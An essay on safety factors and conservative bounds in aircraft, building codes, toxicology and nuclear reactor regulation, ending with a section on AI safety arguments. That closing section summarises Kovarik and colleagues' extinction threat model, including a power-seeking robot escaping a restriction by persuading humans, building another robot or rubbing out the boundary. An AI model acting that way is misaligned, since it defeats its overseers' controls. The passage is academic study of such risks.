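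The US rule for airliners, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety* (1970), applies a factor of 1.5 to the *limit load*, which is roughly the largest load the designers expect in service. At the limit load, the structure must not suffer harmful permanent bending. At 1.5 times that load, called the *ultimate load*, it may bend permanently but must not break. For many airliners, the limit load in an upward manoeuvre is 2.5 times the plane's weight, so the wings must hold 3.75 times its weight.

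Nobody derived the 1.5 safety factor for aircraft from a probability of failure. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, reports that designers in the 1920s used a nominal factor of 2, with different loads for each type of aircraft. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tails, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. By then, aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely, which was good evidence that 1.5 was enough but didn't show that 1.4 would have been too little. Various spacecraft have since flown with 1.4.

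The safety factor is meant to cover loads above the limit, the extra bending that such loads cause, and parts that come out slightly thin. Suppose a drawing allows a part to be between 1.8 and 2.2 mm thick. Under a Space Shuttle rule for parts where strength was critical, engineers calculated with the mean thickness or 1.1 times the minimum, whichever was less, which here is 1.98 mm. A part that came out at 1.8 mm would pass inspection but could carry about 9% less tension than the analysis assumed, which would reduce a factor of 1.4 to about 1.27.

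Zipay and colleagues insist that the factor does not cover analysis mistakes, poor design, material variation or manufacturing errors. They regard it as luck if a misdrilled part survives because of the factor. But *Factor of Uncertainty for Unmanned Air Vehicles (UAV)*, a bulletin on military drones, says the same factor of 1.5 compensates for problems in design, manufacturing and maintenance.

The two accounts differ over what engineers may rely on. A wing's spare strength can cover either a higher load or weaker material, but it cannot cover both in full. If the load is 20% too high and the material 20% too weak, together they use up a safety factor of 1.5 (1.2/0.8). An engineer who accepts weak material because "the factor covers it" therefore uses up protection that someone else was counting on in a storm.

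Storms do sometimes exceed the limit load. In 1966 a BOAC Boeing 707 broke up near Gotemba in Japan when it met a gust considerably stronger than its design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5 g, and landed safely. (This doesn't prove that its wings held more than the ultimate load. Load depends on weight as well as acceleration, and the plane had burned much of its fuel.)

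### Partial factors in building codes

A single factor gives very different protection depending on how much the loads and materials vary. Suppose a beam's strength and its load both follow normal distributions, with means μ_R and μ_S and standard deviations σ_R and σ_S. The *reliability index* is

β = (μ_R − μ_S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²),

and the chance of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies this to a beam whose average strength is twice its average load. The first two columns give standard deviations as percentages of the mean.

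| Spread of load | Spread of strength | Chance of failure with a factor of 2 | Factor needed for a 1 in 14,000 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1 in 258,000 | 1.84 |
| 20% | 10% | 1 in 4,900 | 2.10 |
| 30% | 10% | 1 in 360 | 2.48 |

The last column uses a target from the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design. For ordinary buildings they recommend a β of at least 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure chance of about 1 in 14,000.

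Engineers use *partial factors*, one for each source of uncertainty, and rarely calculate β for each beam. Under the Eurocodes, they usually multiply a building's own weight, which they know fairly well, by 1.35, and the weight of people, furniture and other changing loads by 1.5. They also take a concrete strength that about 95% of samples exceed and divide it by 1.5. If a column carries 100 kN of the building's weight and 50 kN of other loads, the design load is 135 + 75 = 210 kN, so the column needs a strength of 315 kN before dividing by 1.5.

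To calibrate the factors, code writers design a range of typical structures with trial factors and calculate β for each. They then adjust the factors until these values are close to the target. Larsen and Raju, in *Moving Aerospace Structural Design Practice to a Load and Resistance Factor Approach*, discuss bringing this method to aircraft and spacecraft.

Code writers set many of the Eurocode factors mainly by matching designs that long experience had shown to be safe, much as the Air Corps did with its factor of 1.5. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, calls the everyday calculations semi-probabilistic. He adds that probability theory should in principle account for every uncertainty, but that engineers still rely on other safeguards, such as designing structures to be robust.

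### How margins compound

Partial factors stay reasonable because the code writers check them together. If different people each add a margin without looking at the total, the design can be far more conservative than any of them intended.

Suppose a risk is the product of five independent quantities, such as the amount of a pollutant released and the share that people inhale. Each quantity is lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a normal distribution, and the logarithms all have the same standard deviation *s*. An analyst who wants a cautious estimate sets each quantity at its 95th percentile, the value it exceeds one time in 20.

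The logarithm of each quantity is then 1.645*s* above its median, so the logarithm of the product is 8.22*s* above its median. But independent variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only √5 × *s*, or 2.24*s*. The estimate is therefore 3.68 standard deviations above the median, and the true product exceeds it about once in 8,500 cases.

| Quantities set at their 95th percentile | How often the true product is higher |
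|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million |

If each quantity's 95th percentile is twice its median, the estimate for the product of five quantities is 32 times the product's median, while the product's true 95th percentile is only 4.7 times its median. An analyst who wanted the 95th percentile of the product should have set each quantity at about its 77th percentile. As with the truck's crates, this calculation assumes the quantities are independent. If all five rose and fell together, the product would exceed the estimate one time in 20.

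### Cautious estimates and mistaken priorities

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated cancer risk. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Its figure for the most exposed person assumed a whole life spent outdoors at the most polluted spot. It used results from the most sensitive animals and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones. It converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about thirteenfold.

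Choices that might each be defensible alone can together change a risk estimate greatly. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts considered two possible values for each of three factors and found that the highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest.

Nichols and Zeckhauser worry most that overestimating risks distorts comparisons between them. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but an agency overestimates A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are rival pesticides and the agency bans B, farmers will switch to A and more people will get cancer. Extra research can make this worse. When an agency always bases its estimate on the most sensitive species, a substance tested on more species will tend to look more dangerous, just as the largest of many random draws tends to be larger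 than the largest of a few.

Their main real example is the EPA's 1985 decision to reduce lead in gasoline. Critics feared that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk by studying workers who breathed several hundred parts per million and extrapolating to levels more than 1,000 times lower. For lead, by contrast, it counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near existing levels, and it left women out of its estimate of heart disease.

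The lopsided comparison didn't change the decision, because even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was below four cancers a year, while the EPA thought reducing lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. The example therefore shows only how a mistaken ranking could arise. For evidence of actual misallocation, they cite John Morrall's finding that cancer rules tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules did.

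They recommend using the average risk, weighted by probability. Suppose chemical A gives cancer to one person in 10,000 each year, while chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of giving cancer to one in 1,000. A regulator who looks only at the upper bound chooses A, even though B's average risk is one in 20,000, half of A's.

One objection is that B might harm many people at once. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that a thousand deaths together are worse than a thousand separate ones. If simultaneous deaths are worse, a policy maker can give them more weight without asking scientists to exaggerate the risk. But averages require probabilities, which will often be subjective.

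According to a 1991 follow-up article from the Cato Institute, federal agencies were still mixing policy judgements with science in this way, for example by assuming 70 years of continuous exposure. Exposure analysts have since made more use of simulations, drawing every input from its own distribution and taking the 95th percentile of the results. A simpler remedy is to set only some inputs high. If two of the five quantities are set at their 95th percentiles and the other three at their medians, the true product exceeds the estimate about one time in 14.

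### The factor of 100 in toxicology

For harms other than cancer, toxicologists usually start from the highest dose that caused no observable harm in test animals. In 1954 Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, of the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed dividing that dose by 100 to get a safe daily intake for people. If rats tolerate 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the safe intake for people would be 0.5 mg per kilogram, or 35 mg a day for someone who weighs 70 kg.

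Toxicologists usually explain the factor of 100 as 10 × 10. The first ten allows for people being more sensitive than the test animals, and the second for some people being more sensitive than others. Both tens were round numbers chosen by judgement. If the two sensitivity ratios were independent and lognormal, each with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 10, a combined factor of 100 would be too small only one time in 100, and a factor of 26 would be too small one time in 20.

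In the 1990s toxicologists divided each tenfold factor into a part for how the body absorbs and removes a substance and a part for how its tissues respond. The first tenfold factor became 4 × 2.5. A company that can show that people clear its product from their bodies exactly as rats do can replace the 4 with 1, which reduces the overall factor from 100 to 25. Companies without data must use the default, so they have a reason to do the research.

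### Emergency cooling in nuclear reactors

US nuclear regulators went through a similar process with a much more complicated margin. In most reactors, water carries heat away from uranium fuel inside thin metal tubes, called cladding. If a large pipe breaks, the water rushes out as steam and the fuel heats up. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat, so emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the cladding fails. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. US rules limit the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

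When regulators wrote the rules in the early 1970s, nobody could calculate that temperature reliably. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1999) later explained that cautious assumptions were necessary because there was so little experimental evidence. Appendix K to the rules required analysts to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat was 20% above the standard values. If a fuel rod lost good contact with the water, they could not assume that contact returned while the reactor was still emptying. They also had to treat emergency water injected during much of that period as lost through the break.

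These assumptions were meant to give an upper limit on the temperature, not a forecast. *Best-judgment analysis of emergency core cooling system performance*, from the reactor maker Combustion Engineering, pointed out that nobody had quantified how conservative the licensing model was. An operator who calculated 2,190°F knew that the plant met the rule, but not whether the actual temperature would be 2,100°F or 1,400°F.

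#### What the experiments found

The US government built a small reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), and deliberately broke its pipes. The reactor produced 50 megawatts of heat, and its designers scaled its parts to imitate a commercial plant. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes six large-break experiments with nuclear fuel, run under increasingly severe conditions. The cladding temperature stayed well below the licensing limit in these tests.

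In the first nuclear test, water cooled the fuel rods again while the reactor was still emptying, which Appendix K did not let analysts assume. Further tests showed that this early cooling would occur unless the main pumps stopped at the moment of the break, without the flywheels that normally keep them turning. Only a small part of the emergency water escaped through the break, so another prescribed assumption was too pessimistic.

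In one test, L2-5, the experimenters suppressed the early cooling by stopping the pumps almost as soon as the pipe broke and disconnecting their flywheels. They also delayed the emergency water to imitate a loss of outside power. The cladding still peaked at about 1,480°F, some 720°F below the limit. That gap doesn't directly measure how far Appendix K overstated temperatures, because the limit is not what the model would have calculated for LOFT. LOFT's fuel was also only about half as long as a commercial reactor's.

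Another worry was that the thermometers had cooled the fuel, because engineers had attached them to the outside of the cladding, where they acted like small fins. Modro and colleagues conclude that the early cooling was real but the readings were somewhat too low, and that researchers had not yet agreed on a correction.

#### The 1988 rule

LOFT was part of a very large research effort, and the NRC's *Compendium of ECCS research for realistic LOCA analysis* lists 736 references. In September 1988 the Commission announced in the Federal Register (1988) that operators could use a realistic calculation instead of following Appendix K. They would have to compare it with experiments, estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability of staying below the limits. The Commission considered the 95th percentile high enough, but acknowledged that such a complex calculation could not give a fully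 rigorous probability.

Engineers can estimate that percentile by running the computer model 59 times, drawing all the uncertain inputs at random each time. If the 95th percentile were above 2,200°F, the chance that all 59 runs stayed below 2,200°F would be less than 5%, by the same arithmetic as for random tests of a controller. Because each run varies all the inputs at once, the analyst doesn't have to set every one at its worst value.

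Some commenters objected to the change, including one who saw nothing wrong with large margins and argued that the change was illegal because its only purpose was to save money. The Commission replied that large margins had served the public well in 1974, when little was known, but that keeping unnecessary ones used up resources that could improve safety elsewhere. It also considered a large pipe break so unlikely that the choice of method would have little effect on public risk. By that reasoning, the extra margin had added very little safety, so relaxing it would do little harm.

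The main gain for operators was permission to run some reactors at higher power. The Commission estimated that a 5% increase would save between $18 million and $127 million per plant over time in replacement electricity costs. Other plants could save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs. Safety could also improve, because operators with more freedom to arrange the fuel could reduce the neutron bombardment that makes a reactor vessel brittle. But they might also use the new margin to justify smaller emergency systems, so the net effect on safety would differ from plant to plant.

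The research also found that one formula Appendix K had accepted, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, was too optimistic in some conditions because it overstated how well steam cooled the fuel. The Commission let operators keep the formula in models it had already approved, because the rest of the model was so pessimistic. But if an operator changed the model in a way that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more, the operator had to stop using the formula wherever it was too optimistic. A large overall margin can hide errors like this for years, so it is important to find them before removing the margin.

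Operators could also keep using Appendix K indefinitely, and another NRC (1999) paper reported that most evaluations still relied on it. By then some operators had better instruments for measuring power and wanted an allowance smaller than 2%. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999) reviewed a proposal to permit this. If a plant can measure its power to within 0.6%, for example, it can raise its power by about 1.4% and stay within the original allowance. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Westinghouse and others have used realistic methods for large breaks since the mid-1990s, partly to gain margin.

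### Should probabilities replace safety factors?

Where better knowledge justifies it, engineers can replace a fixed margin with a probability. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that they should do so everywhere. Load and strength both vary, so their ratio does too. The paper concludes that a single value of that ratio has no engineering significance and that the probability of failure matters instead. The beams with a safety factor of 2 support this argument, since their chances of failure ranged from 1 in 360 to 1 in 258,000.

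But those probabilities depend on assumptions that are hard to check. For the beam with a 20% spread in load and a 10% spread in strength, normal distributions gave a failure chance of 1 in 4,900. If both quantities are lognormal instead, with the same means and standard deviations, the chance is about 1 in 1,400. An engineer would need many measurements of extreme loads to know which is right.

Design mistakes matter even more. Take the beam that just meets the 1 in 14,000 target, and suppose that one design in 1,000 contains an error that halves the beam's strength. About 41% of those faulty beams will fail, which adds a risk of roughly 1 in 2,400, nearly six times the original risk. Nobody can look up the rate of such errors the way they can look up the strength of steel.

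Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and estimating how much a safety measure would help. In most applications, however, it cannot give an objective probability of failure, and engineers need safety factors for dangers that have no meaningful probability. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, makes the same point about safe design in general.

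This defence of safety factors seems right for dangers that extra strength would resist. A stronger beam can survive many mistakes its designer never imagined. But the Tacoma bridge also failed in a way its designers had not considered, and a larger factor on wind pressure would have been the wrong remedy. Engineers also can't use this defence to justify a factor of 1.5 rather than 3. For that, they need either a record of similar designs or some estimate of the odds.

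*Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed a compromise in which the engineer chooses an acceptable risk for the known variations and adds an uncertainty factor for incomplete knowledge. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, treat safety factors as methods for reaching a decision, not as tests of whether the decision is right. People use the factors partly for their simplicity and partly because they can't or won't wait for better data. An engineer can therefore follow the 1.5 rule while supporting research that might change it.

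### A number to multiply

All these factors start from a finite quantity that someone can measure or estimate. Flight tests and weather records inform the limit load of a wing, and animal experiments give the dose that toxicologists divide by 100. Even a crude factor therefore gives a definite requirement. A wing that must hold 3.75 times the plane's weight is heavier than one that must hold 2.5 times, but engineers can build and test it. If the factor is too large, they can measure the quantity more precisely and reduce the factor, as the reactor operators did with their 2%.

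Dividing a harmless dose by 100 works only if a harmless dose exists. The EPA's usual model for cancer, as Nichols and Zeckhauser describe it, assumed that a single molecule could be enough to cause the disease. Under that assumption, no dose is harmless. Regulators could estimate how the risk fell with the dose and decide how much risk to accept. Or they could insist on no risk, as Congress did in 1958 with the Delaney clause, which barred any amount of a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals.

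## How tight a conservative model must be

Under a rule like the Delaney clause, any bound above zero is a reason to say no. Most decisions allow some harm, so a bound can overstate the harm and still lead to the right answer. How far it can overstate it depends on whether someone is choosing between options or checking one option against a limit.

### What the slack factor guarantees

Let *L* be an option's true harm and *B* its bound. Suppose that for every option *B* lies between *L* and *cL*, so that no slack factor is larger than *c*. If a planner picks the option with the lowest bound, its true harm is at most *c* times the lowest harm available. To see why, call the chosen option *j* and the truly best one *i*. Then

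*L*ⱼ ≤ *B*ⱼ ≤ *B*ᵢ ≤ *cL*ᵢ.

The middle step holds because *j* has the lowest bound. So a planner whose bounds are never more than twice the true harm will do at most twice as much harm as necessary. Knowing only *c*, we can't guarantee a better result. If two options have true harms of 1 and *c*, both bounds could equal *c*, and the planner might pick the worse one.

Suppose a regulator accepts any option whose bound is at most some limit *T*. She will never accept an option whose true harm exceeds *T*, because the true harm is no higher than the bound. She will always accept an option whose true harm is at most *T*/*c*, because *B* is then at most *cL*, which is at most *T*. If the true harm lies between *T*/*c* and *T*, she may reject an acceptable option.

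If the slack is the same for every option, each bound is the true harm multiplied by *c*, so the ranking is exact even if *c* is a million. The quality of the choice therefore depends on how much the slack varies between options. If every slack factor lies between *a* and *c*, the same chain of inequalities shows that the chosen option does at most *c*/*a* times the harm of the best one.

The table applies this to three designs. The limit on the failure rate is 0.001.

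| Design | True failure rate | Bound with a slack of 10 | Bound with uneven slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 (slack 100) |
| Second | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 (slack 5) |
| Third | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.0008 (slack 2) |

With a slack of 10 throughout, the designer correctly picks the first design, but the slack is large enough that she wrongly rejects the third, whose true failure rate is well below the limit. With uneven slack, all three designs pass (the first only just), but the unevenness leads her to pick the second, which fails three times as often as the first.

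An option passes if its slack is at most *T*/*L*. That ratio is 100 for the first design and only 2.5 for the third. A crude analysis is therefore enough for a very safe design, but a design near the limit needs a careful one.

Extremely pessimistic bounds are seldom equally loose for every option, because most harms have a maximum. If the bounds for all three designs were 100,000 times too high, they would be 1, 3 and 40, still in the right order. But a failure rate can't exceed 1, so an analyst would report 1 for each design and lose the ranking. Options tie against an all-powerful adversary for the same reason.

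(If the best option does no harm at all, slack factors don't work, because any positive bound is infinitely many times too high. The planner can use differences instead. If no bound exceeds the true harm by more than *e*, the option with the lowest bound is within *e* of the best.)

### Where uneven slack comes from

Nichols and Zeckhauser make the point about equal slack in their criticism of cancer regulation. If agencies exaggerated every risk to the same degree, they write, the public would overestimate the dangers but could still compare them. In practice, agencies exaggerate more when they know less about a risk. In the air bag debate, people considered estimates of lives saved very far apart if they differed by a factor of two, but estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. An analyst who always uses the highest estimate will therefore overstate the risk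 of carcinogens much more than the benefit of air bags.

The same thing happens early in an investigation, when data are scarce. In the late 1970s the EPA gave high priority to benzene from one type of chemical plant, using emission estimates about five times as high as its final ones. New products are also at a disadvantage, because nobody knows how people will use them and so the analyst makes cautious assumptions. The older products they would replace may never be assessed. A worst-case comparison can therefore favour the familiar option because people know more about it, even if it is more dangerous.

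So tightening a single bound can make a choice worse. In the earlier example, three designs each have a slack of 10. If analysts study only the second design and reduce its slack to 2, its bound falls to 0.00006, below the first design's 0.0001, and the designer switches to a design that fails three times as often. This happens even though every bound is still true and one has become more accurate. It cannot happen in a pass/fail test, where reducing a bound that remains valid can only add correct acceptances.

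Analysts who compare options should therefore study all of them equally closely, or at least the leading candidates. They can also check whether one option's bound is more than *c* times another's. If it is, the option with the higher bound is worse, because its harm is at least its bound divided by *c*, which still exceeds the other option's bound.

It is risky to assume that an estimate has a lot of slack just because it is meant to be cautious. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputes the view, popular in Congress, that risk experts are too cautious.

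### How large a set each option withstands

When every option has the same worst case, a designer can instead compare how much error each option tolerates. She sets the largest loss she can accept, starts from her best estimate of the unknown quantities, and finds, for each option, the smallest error in that estimate that would push the loss above her limit. The size of that error is the option's *stability radius*. Control engineers already use a stability radius, 1/*μ*, which is the size of the smallest permitted error that makes a machine unstable.

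Statistics and optimization have versions of the same idea. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (2026) applies it to statistics, where the radius is the smallest change to an analysis that would reverse its conclusion. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) uses the radius to measure how far the data can move before a plan stops being optimal or nearly so. This is usually stricter than requiring the plan to stay acceptable, because a plan can remain acceptable long after a better one exists.

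Ben-Haim (2010), an engineer at the Technion in Israel, has built a general method on this idea, called *info-gap theory*. It uses a family of uncertainty sets *U*(*h*) around the estimate, which grow as the number *h* grows, usually without limit. The robustness of an option *x* is

the largest *h* for which max over *z* in *U*(*h*) of *ℓ*(*x, z*) ≤ *T*,

and the rule is to choose the option with the greatest robustness. The user has to know what loss she can accept, but doesn't have to know how wrong her estimate might be.

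Suppose a company can build either an earth bank or a steel barrier to protect its warehouse from a river. If the river rises *h* feet above the forecast, the total cost in millions of dollars is 2 + 2*h* with the bank and 6 + *h* with the barrier. In either case the cost is capped at 40, when the company has lost everything on the site.

| | Earth bank | Steel barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost if the forecast is right | $2 million | $6 million |
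| Cost if the river rises 10 feet above it | $22 million | $16 million |
| Cost in the worst case, with no limit on the river | $40 million | $40 million |
| Largest rise that keeps the cost to $8 million | 3 feet | 2 feet |
| Largest rise that keeps the cost to $12 million | 5 feet | 6 feet |

With no limit on the river, the maximin rule cannot separate the two. If the company would go bankrupt at any cost above $8 million, info-gap theory favours the bank, which keeps the company alive over a wider range of floods. (Minimax regret would favour the barrier, because the bank could cost up to $15 million more.)

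Suppose instead that the company thinks the river could rise by at most 10 feet. The maximin rule now selects the barrier, although a cost of $16 million would bankrupt the company, as would $22 million. Ben-Haim says it is very common for no option to guarantee an acceptable result, and he would still choose the bank. His recommendation would change to the barrier if the company could survive a cost of $12 million. The ranking also doesn't show whether the bank is good enough, since three feet may be very little for that river. Ben-Haim treats "how robust is robust enough?" as a value judgement that the calculation can inform but not settle.

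### Testing imported animals

*Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011) compares info-gap theory with other methods on a more realistic problem. A customs inspector has to decide how many animals to test in a herd of 250. In the paper's example, a missed infection costs 10 million, destroying the herd costs 100,000, and testing ten animals costs 81,000. The inspector knows only that each animal's chance of being infected is very small. For each expected loss the inspector might accept, the table shows the most robust number of tests and the highest infection chance it withstands.

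| Acceptable expected loss | Animals to test | Highest infection chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 2 | 0.021% |
| 1 million | 4 | 0.043% |
| 2 million | 6 | 0.091% |
| 3 million | 10 | 0.148% |
| 4 million | 13 | 0.216% |

An inspector can read the table in either direction. If she thinks the infection chance could be as high as 0.148%, she should test ten animals and accept an expected loss of up to 3 million. Troffaes and Gosling prove that, under fairly mild conditions, info-gap theory and the minimax rule agree in this way once the limit and the size of the set match. The practical advantage of info-gap theory is that the inspector sees the whole trade-off before she commits to a size.

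They also describe cases in which one of the methods rates two options equally although one is clearly better. Suppose one option does no harm until the error exceeds 1, and another does none until the error exceeds 2. For errors of up to 1, the minimax rule rates them equally, while info-gap theory with a loss limit of zero favors the second. Now suppose the worst losses of two options are *h* and *h* + 1, and both jump by 3 when *h* passes 1. With a loss limit of 3, both options fail at the same point, so info-gap theory rates them equally, even though the first always has the smaller worst loss. A designer can avoid both mistakes by using each method to break the other's ties.

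### Sniedovich's criticism

The sharpest critic of info-gap theory has been Moshe Sniedovich, whose example of the building owner appeared earlier. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, Sniedovich (2007) first argues that the theory is not new, because its choice is exactly the one the maximin rule gives in a simple game. The decision maker chooses an option and a size *h* together, and Nature then picks the worst case in *U*(*h*). She receives *h* if the option stays within the limit throughout *U*(*h*) and nothing otherwise.

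Ben-Haim replies that the two rules can lead to different actions, as they did for the warehouse when the company expected a rise of at most 10 feet. He accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice over some set. But the company cannot adjust its beliefs about the river to make that description fit. Both men seem to be right, because info-gap theory has the mathematical form of a maximin problem but can lead to a different choice than the maximin rule applied to the set the user believes in.

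The more important objection is that the method examines only the neighbourhood of an estimate. Ben-Haim recommends it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be a wild guess and the true value may lie far from it. Sniedovich (2012) calls this use of the stability radius a prime example of an incautious approach to uncertainty.

*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, an online series, contains a counterexample from 2009, restated here with numbers. Suppose an unknown quantity could lie anywhere from −100 to 100, and the estimate is 0. Option P is acceptable only if the quantity is within 2 of the estimate. Option Q is unacceptable only if the quantity is between 1 and 3 from the estimate on either side. P has a robustness of 2 and Q has a robustness of 1, so P ranks higher under info-gap theory, even though P is acceptable in 2% of the range and Q in 98%.

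Whether this is a mistake depends on how accurate the estimate is. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, P works about 95% of the time and Q about 69%. If the standard deviation is 20, P works about 8% of the time and Q about 92%. Chen and colleagues' two controllers behaved similarly. The one with the larger margin was less reliable because it failed much more often beyond that margin.

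Ben-Haim answers that the method is not local, since the sets usually expand without limit. This doesn't seem to meet the objection, because the calculation for each option stops at its first failure, and nothing further out can affect its score. His better answer is that the method doesn't assume the estimate is right, and only measures how wrong it could be before the plan fails. Someone who has to act on a poor estimate will still want to know this. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* addresses the question for tuberculosis programmes.

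His best defence is what he calls proxy theorems, which give conditions under which a more robust option is also more likely to succeed. The simplest condition is that one option succeeds in every case where the other does. The bank keeps the company alive in any flood up to three feet above the forecast, while the barrier does so only up to two feet, so the bank is at least as likely to save the company, however likely each flood is. P and Q don't meet this condition, because each works in some cases where the other fails.

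An adversary whose strength varies along a single scale meets this condition, because a stronger adversary can do everything a weaker one can. Diffie and Hellman's estimate of the work an eavesdropper would need was in effect a stability radius. It distinguishes their scheme from the toy version, whereas assuming an unlimited attacker does not, since that attacker could break both.

When several quantities are unknown, the ranking also depends on how the analyst measures distance. Suppose one plan fails if prices are 20% off the forecast, and another fails if demand is 30% off. Measured in percentage error, the second plan is more robust. But if price forecasts are typically wrong by 5% and demand forecasts by 15%, the first plan fails at four times the typical error and the second at only twice, so the first is more robust by that measure. *Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* therefore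 treats the measure of distance and the set of permitted changes as part of the scientific specification, to be declared openly. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* scales errors by an expert's rough judgement of how far off the estimate may be, and stresses that this judgement is not an upper limit.

Sniedovich (2014), in *Response to Burgman and Regan*, again described the info-gap measure as a reinvention of the stability radius. For a designer, the name matters less than whether the estimate is trustworthy and whether options that tolerate larger deviations from it also fail less often.

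### Practical tests

A designer can check fairly quickly whether a worst-case bound is useful. The first test is to change the design and see whether the bound moves. It should move because the harm changes, not only because the price does, so it helps to list harm and price separately. Sniedovich's building owner would then have seen that her sixth scenario did the same damage in every row.

The designer should also check whether any feasible option passes, including doing nothing. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of that principle fails this test. It requires regulation even without proof that significant harm is likely, but both regulation and inaction create risks. He rejects the principle "because it leads in no directions at all". For example, if a town closes a bridge because it might collapse, its ambulances must take a longer road.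 If the town applied the same standard to the risk from that delay, it would also have to keep the bridge open.

When every option fails, the options may all be dangerous or the bound may be too loose. To tell which, the designer can look for a demonstrated bad case, meaning a situation that the model allows and that she can show is harmful. If the worst one she finds does harm *D*, the true worst case is at least *D*, so the slack is at most *B*/*D*. Upper and lower bounds on *μ* work the same way. Suppose the third design in the earlier table has a bound of 0.004, and testers show that it fails at a rate of at least 0.0002 under some conditions the model allows. The slack is then at most 20, even though the true worst-case rate is unknown.

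A demonstrated case far below the bound is harder to interpret, because the search may have been poor. The designer needs to know how hard people looked, and whether they looked where an opponent would. The case must also be possible in the real system. If it depends on an action the system cannot take, it shows that the calculation is accurate for a set that is too large.

These figures also show whether a tighter bound could change the decision:

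- If *B* is at or below the limit, the option already passes, and a tighter bound would only confirm it.
- If *D* is above the limit, the option fails, and no analysis can rescue it without changing the design or showing that the bad case is impossible.
- If the limit lies between *D* and *B*, a tighter bound might turn a rejection into an acceptance.

Halton and colleagues' masses and springs were an example of the last case, so the question deserved more thought, and a short argument from physics settled it.

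### When tightening is not worth the cost

Even when a tighter bound might change the decision, it may cost more than it saves. Suppose a better analysis costs $200,000 and strengthening the design costs $500,000. If the analysis has a 30% chance of clearing the existing design, it saves $150,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company should strengthen the design without it. The analysis would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 40%. This may be partly why so many reactor operators kept using Appendix K, since a plant that already passed often had little to gain from a realistic calculation.

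It is usually fastest to calculate a crude bound for every option, accept those that pass if passing is all that's required, and then search for bad cases among the rest. ONERA's preferred search for destabilizing errors took less than a second on average for 28 of the 29 problems with real unknowns, and 47 seconds for the biochemical network. Tightening the upper bounds can take far longer, so it makes sense to do that last.

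A designer who wants the best option, not just an acceptable one, has to be more careful about stopping early. She can stop when one option's bound is below the harm demonstrated for each of the others, because that option must be the best. She can also stop when *c* is so close to 1 that a wrong choice would hardly matter. Otherwise it makes sense to divide her effort evenly among the few options that could still be best.

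## Ideal-optimizer bounds in AI safety theory

Several well-known arguments in AI safety place no limit on the agent. The simplest practical way a designer can test these arguments is to change the design and see whether the bound changes.

### Goals "pursued to the extreme"

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal, "pursued to the extreme", would end in human extinction. They call it Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They assume an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimization so that they don't have to forecast the capabilities of future systems.

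Kovarik and colleagues set out a typical argument for the hypothesis in four steps. First, any goal that people write down will be an imperfect version of what they want, because ideas like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. Second, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as raw material. Third, if the disruption goes far enough, everyone dies, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. Fourth, restrictions won't prevent this, because a powerful enough agent can get around them. To illustrate the last step, they imagine a useful but power-seeking robot whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a human to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or exploit an effect unknown to its makers.

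Kovarik and colleagues distinguish a *weak* version of the hypothesis, in which extinction follows only in the limit of extreme optimization, from a *quantitative* version, which would estimate how much optimization it takes and how that depends on the goal. Their paper is about the weak version, and they deliberately leave open both how much optimization is enough and whether the weak version is true. They point out that someone who doubts that AI is dangerous could still accept the weak version, because the extreme may be unreachable.

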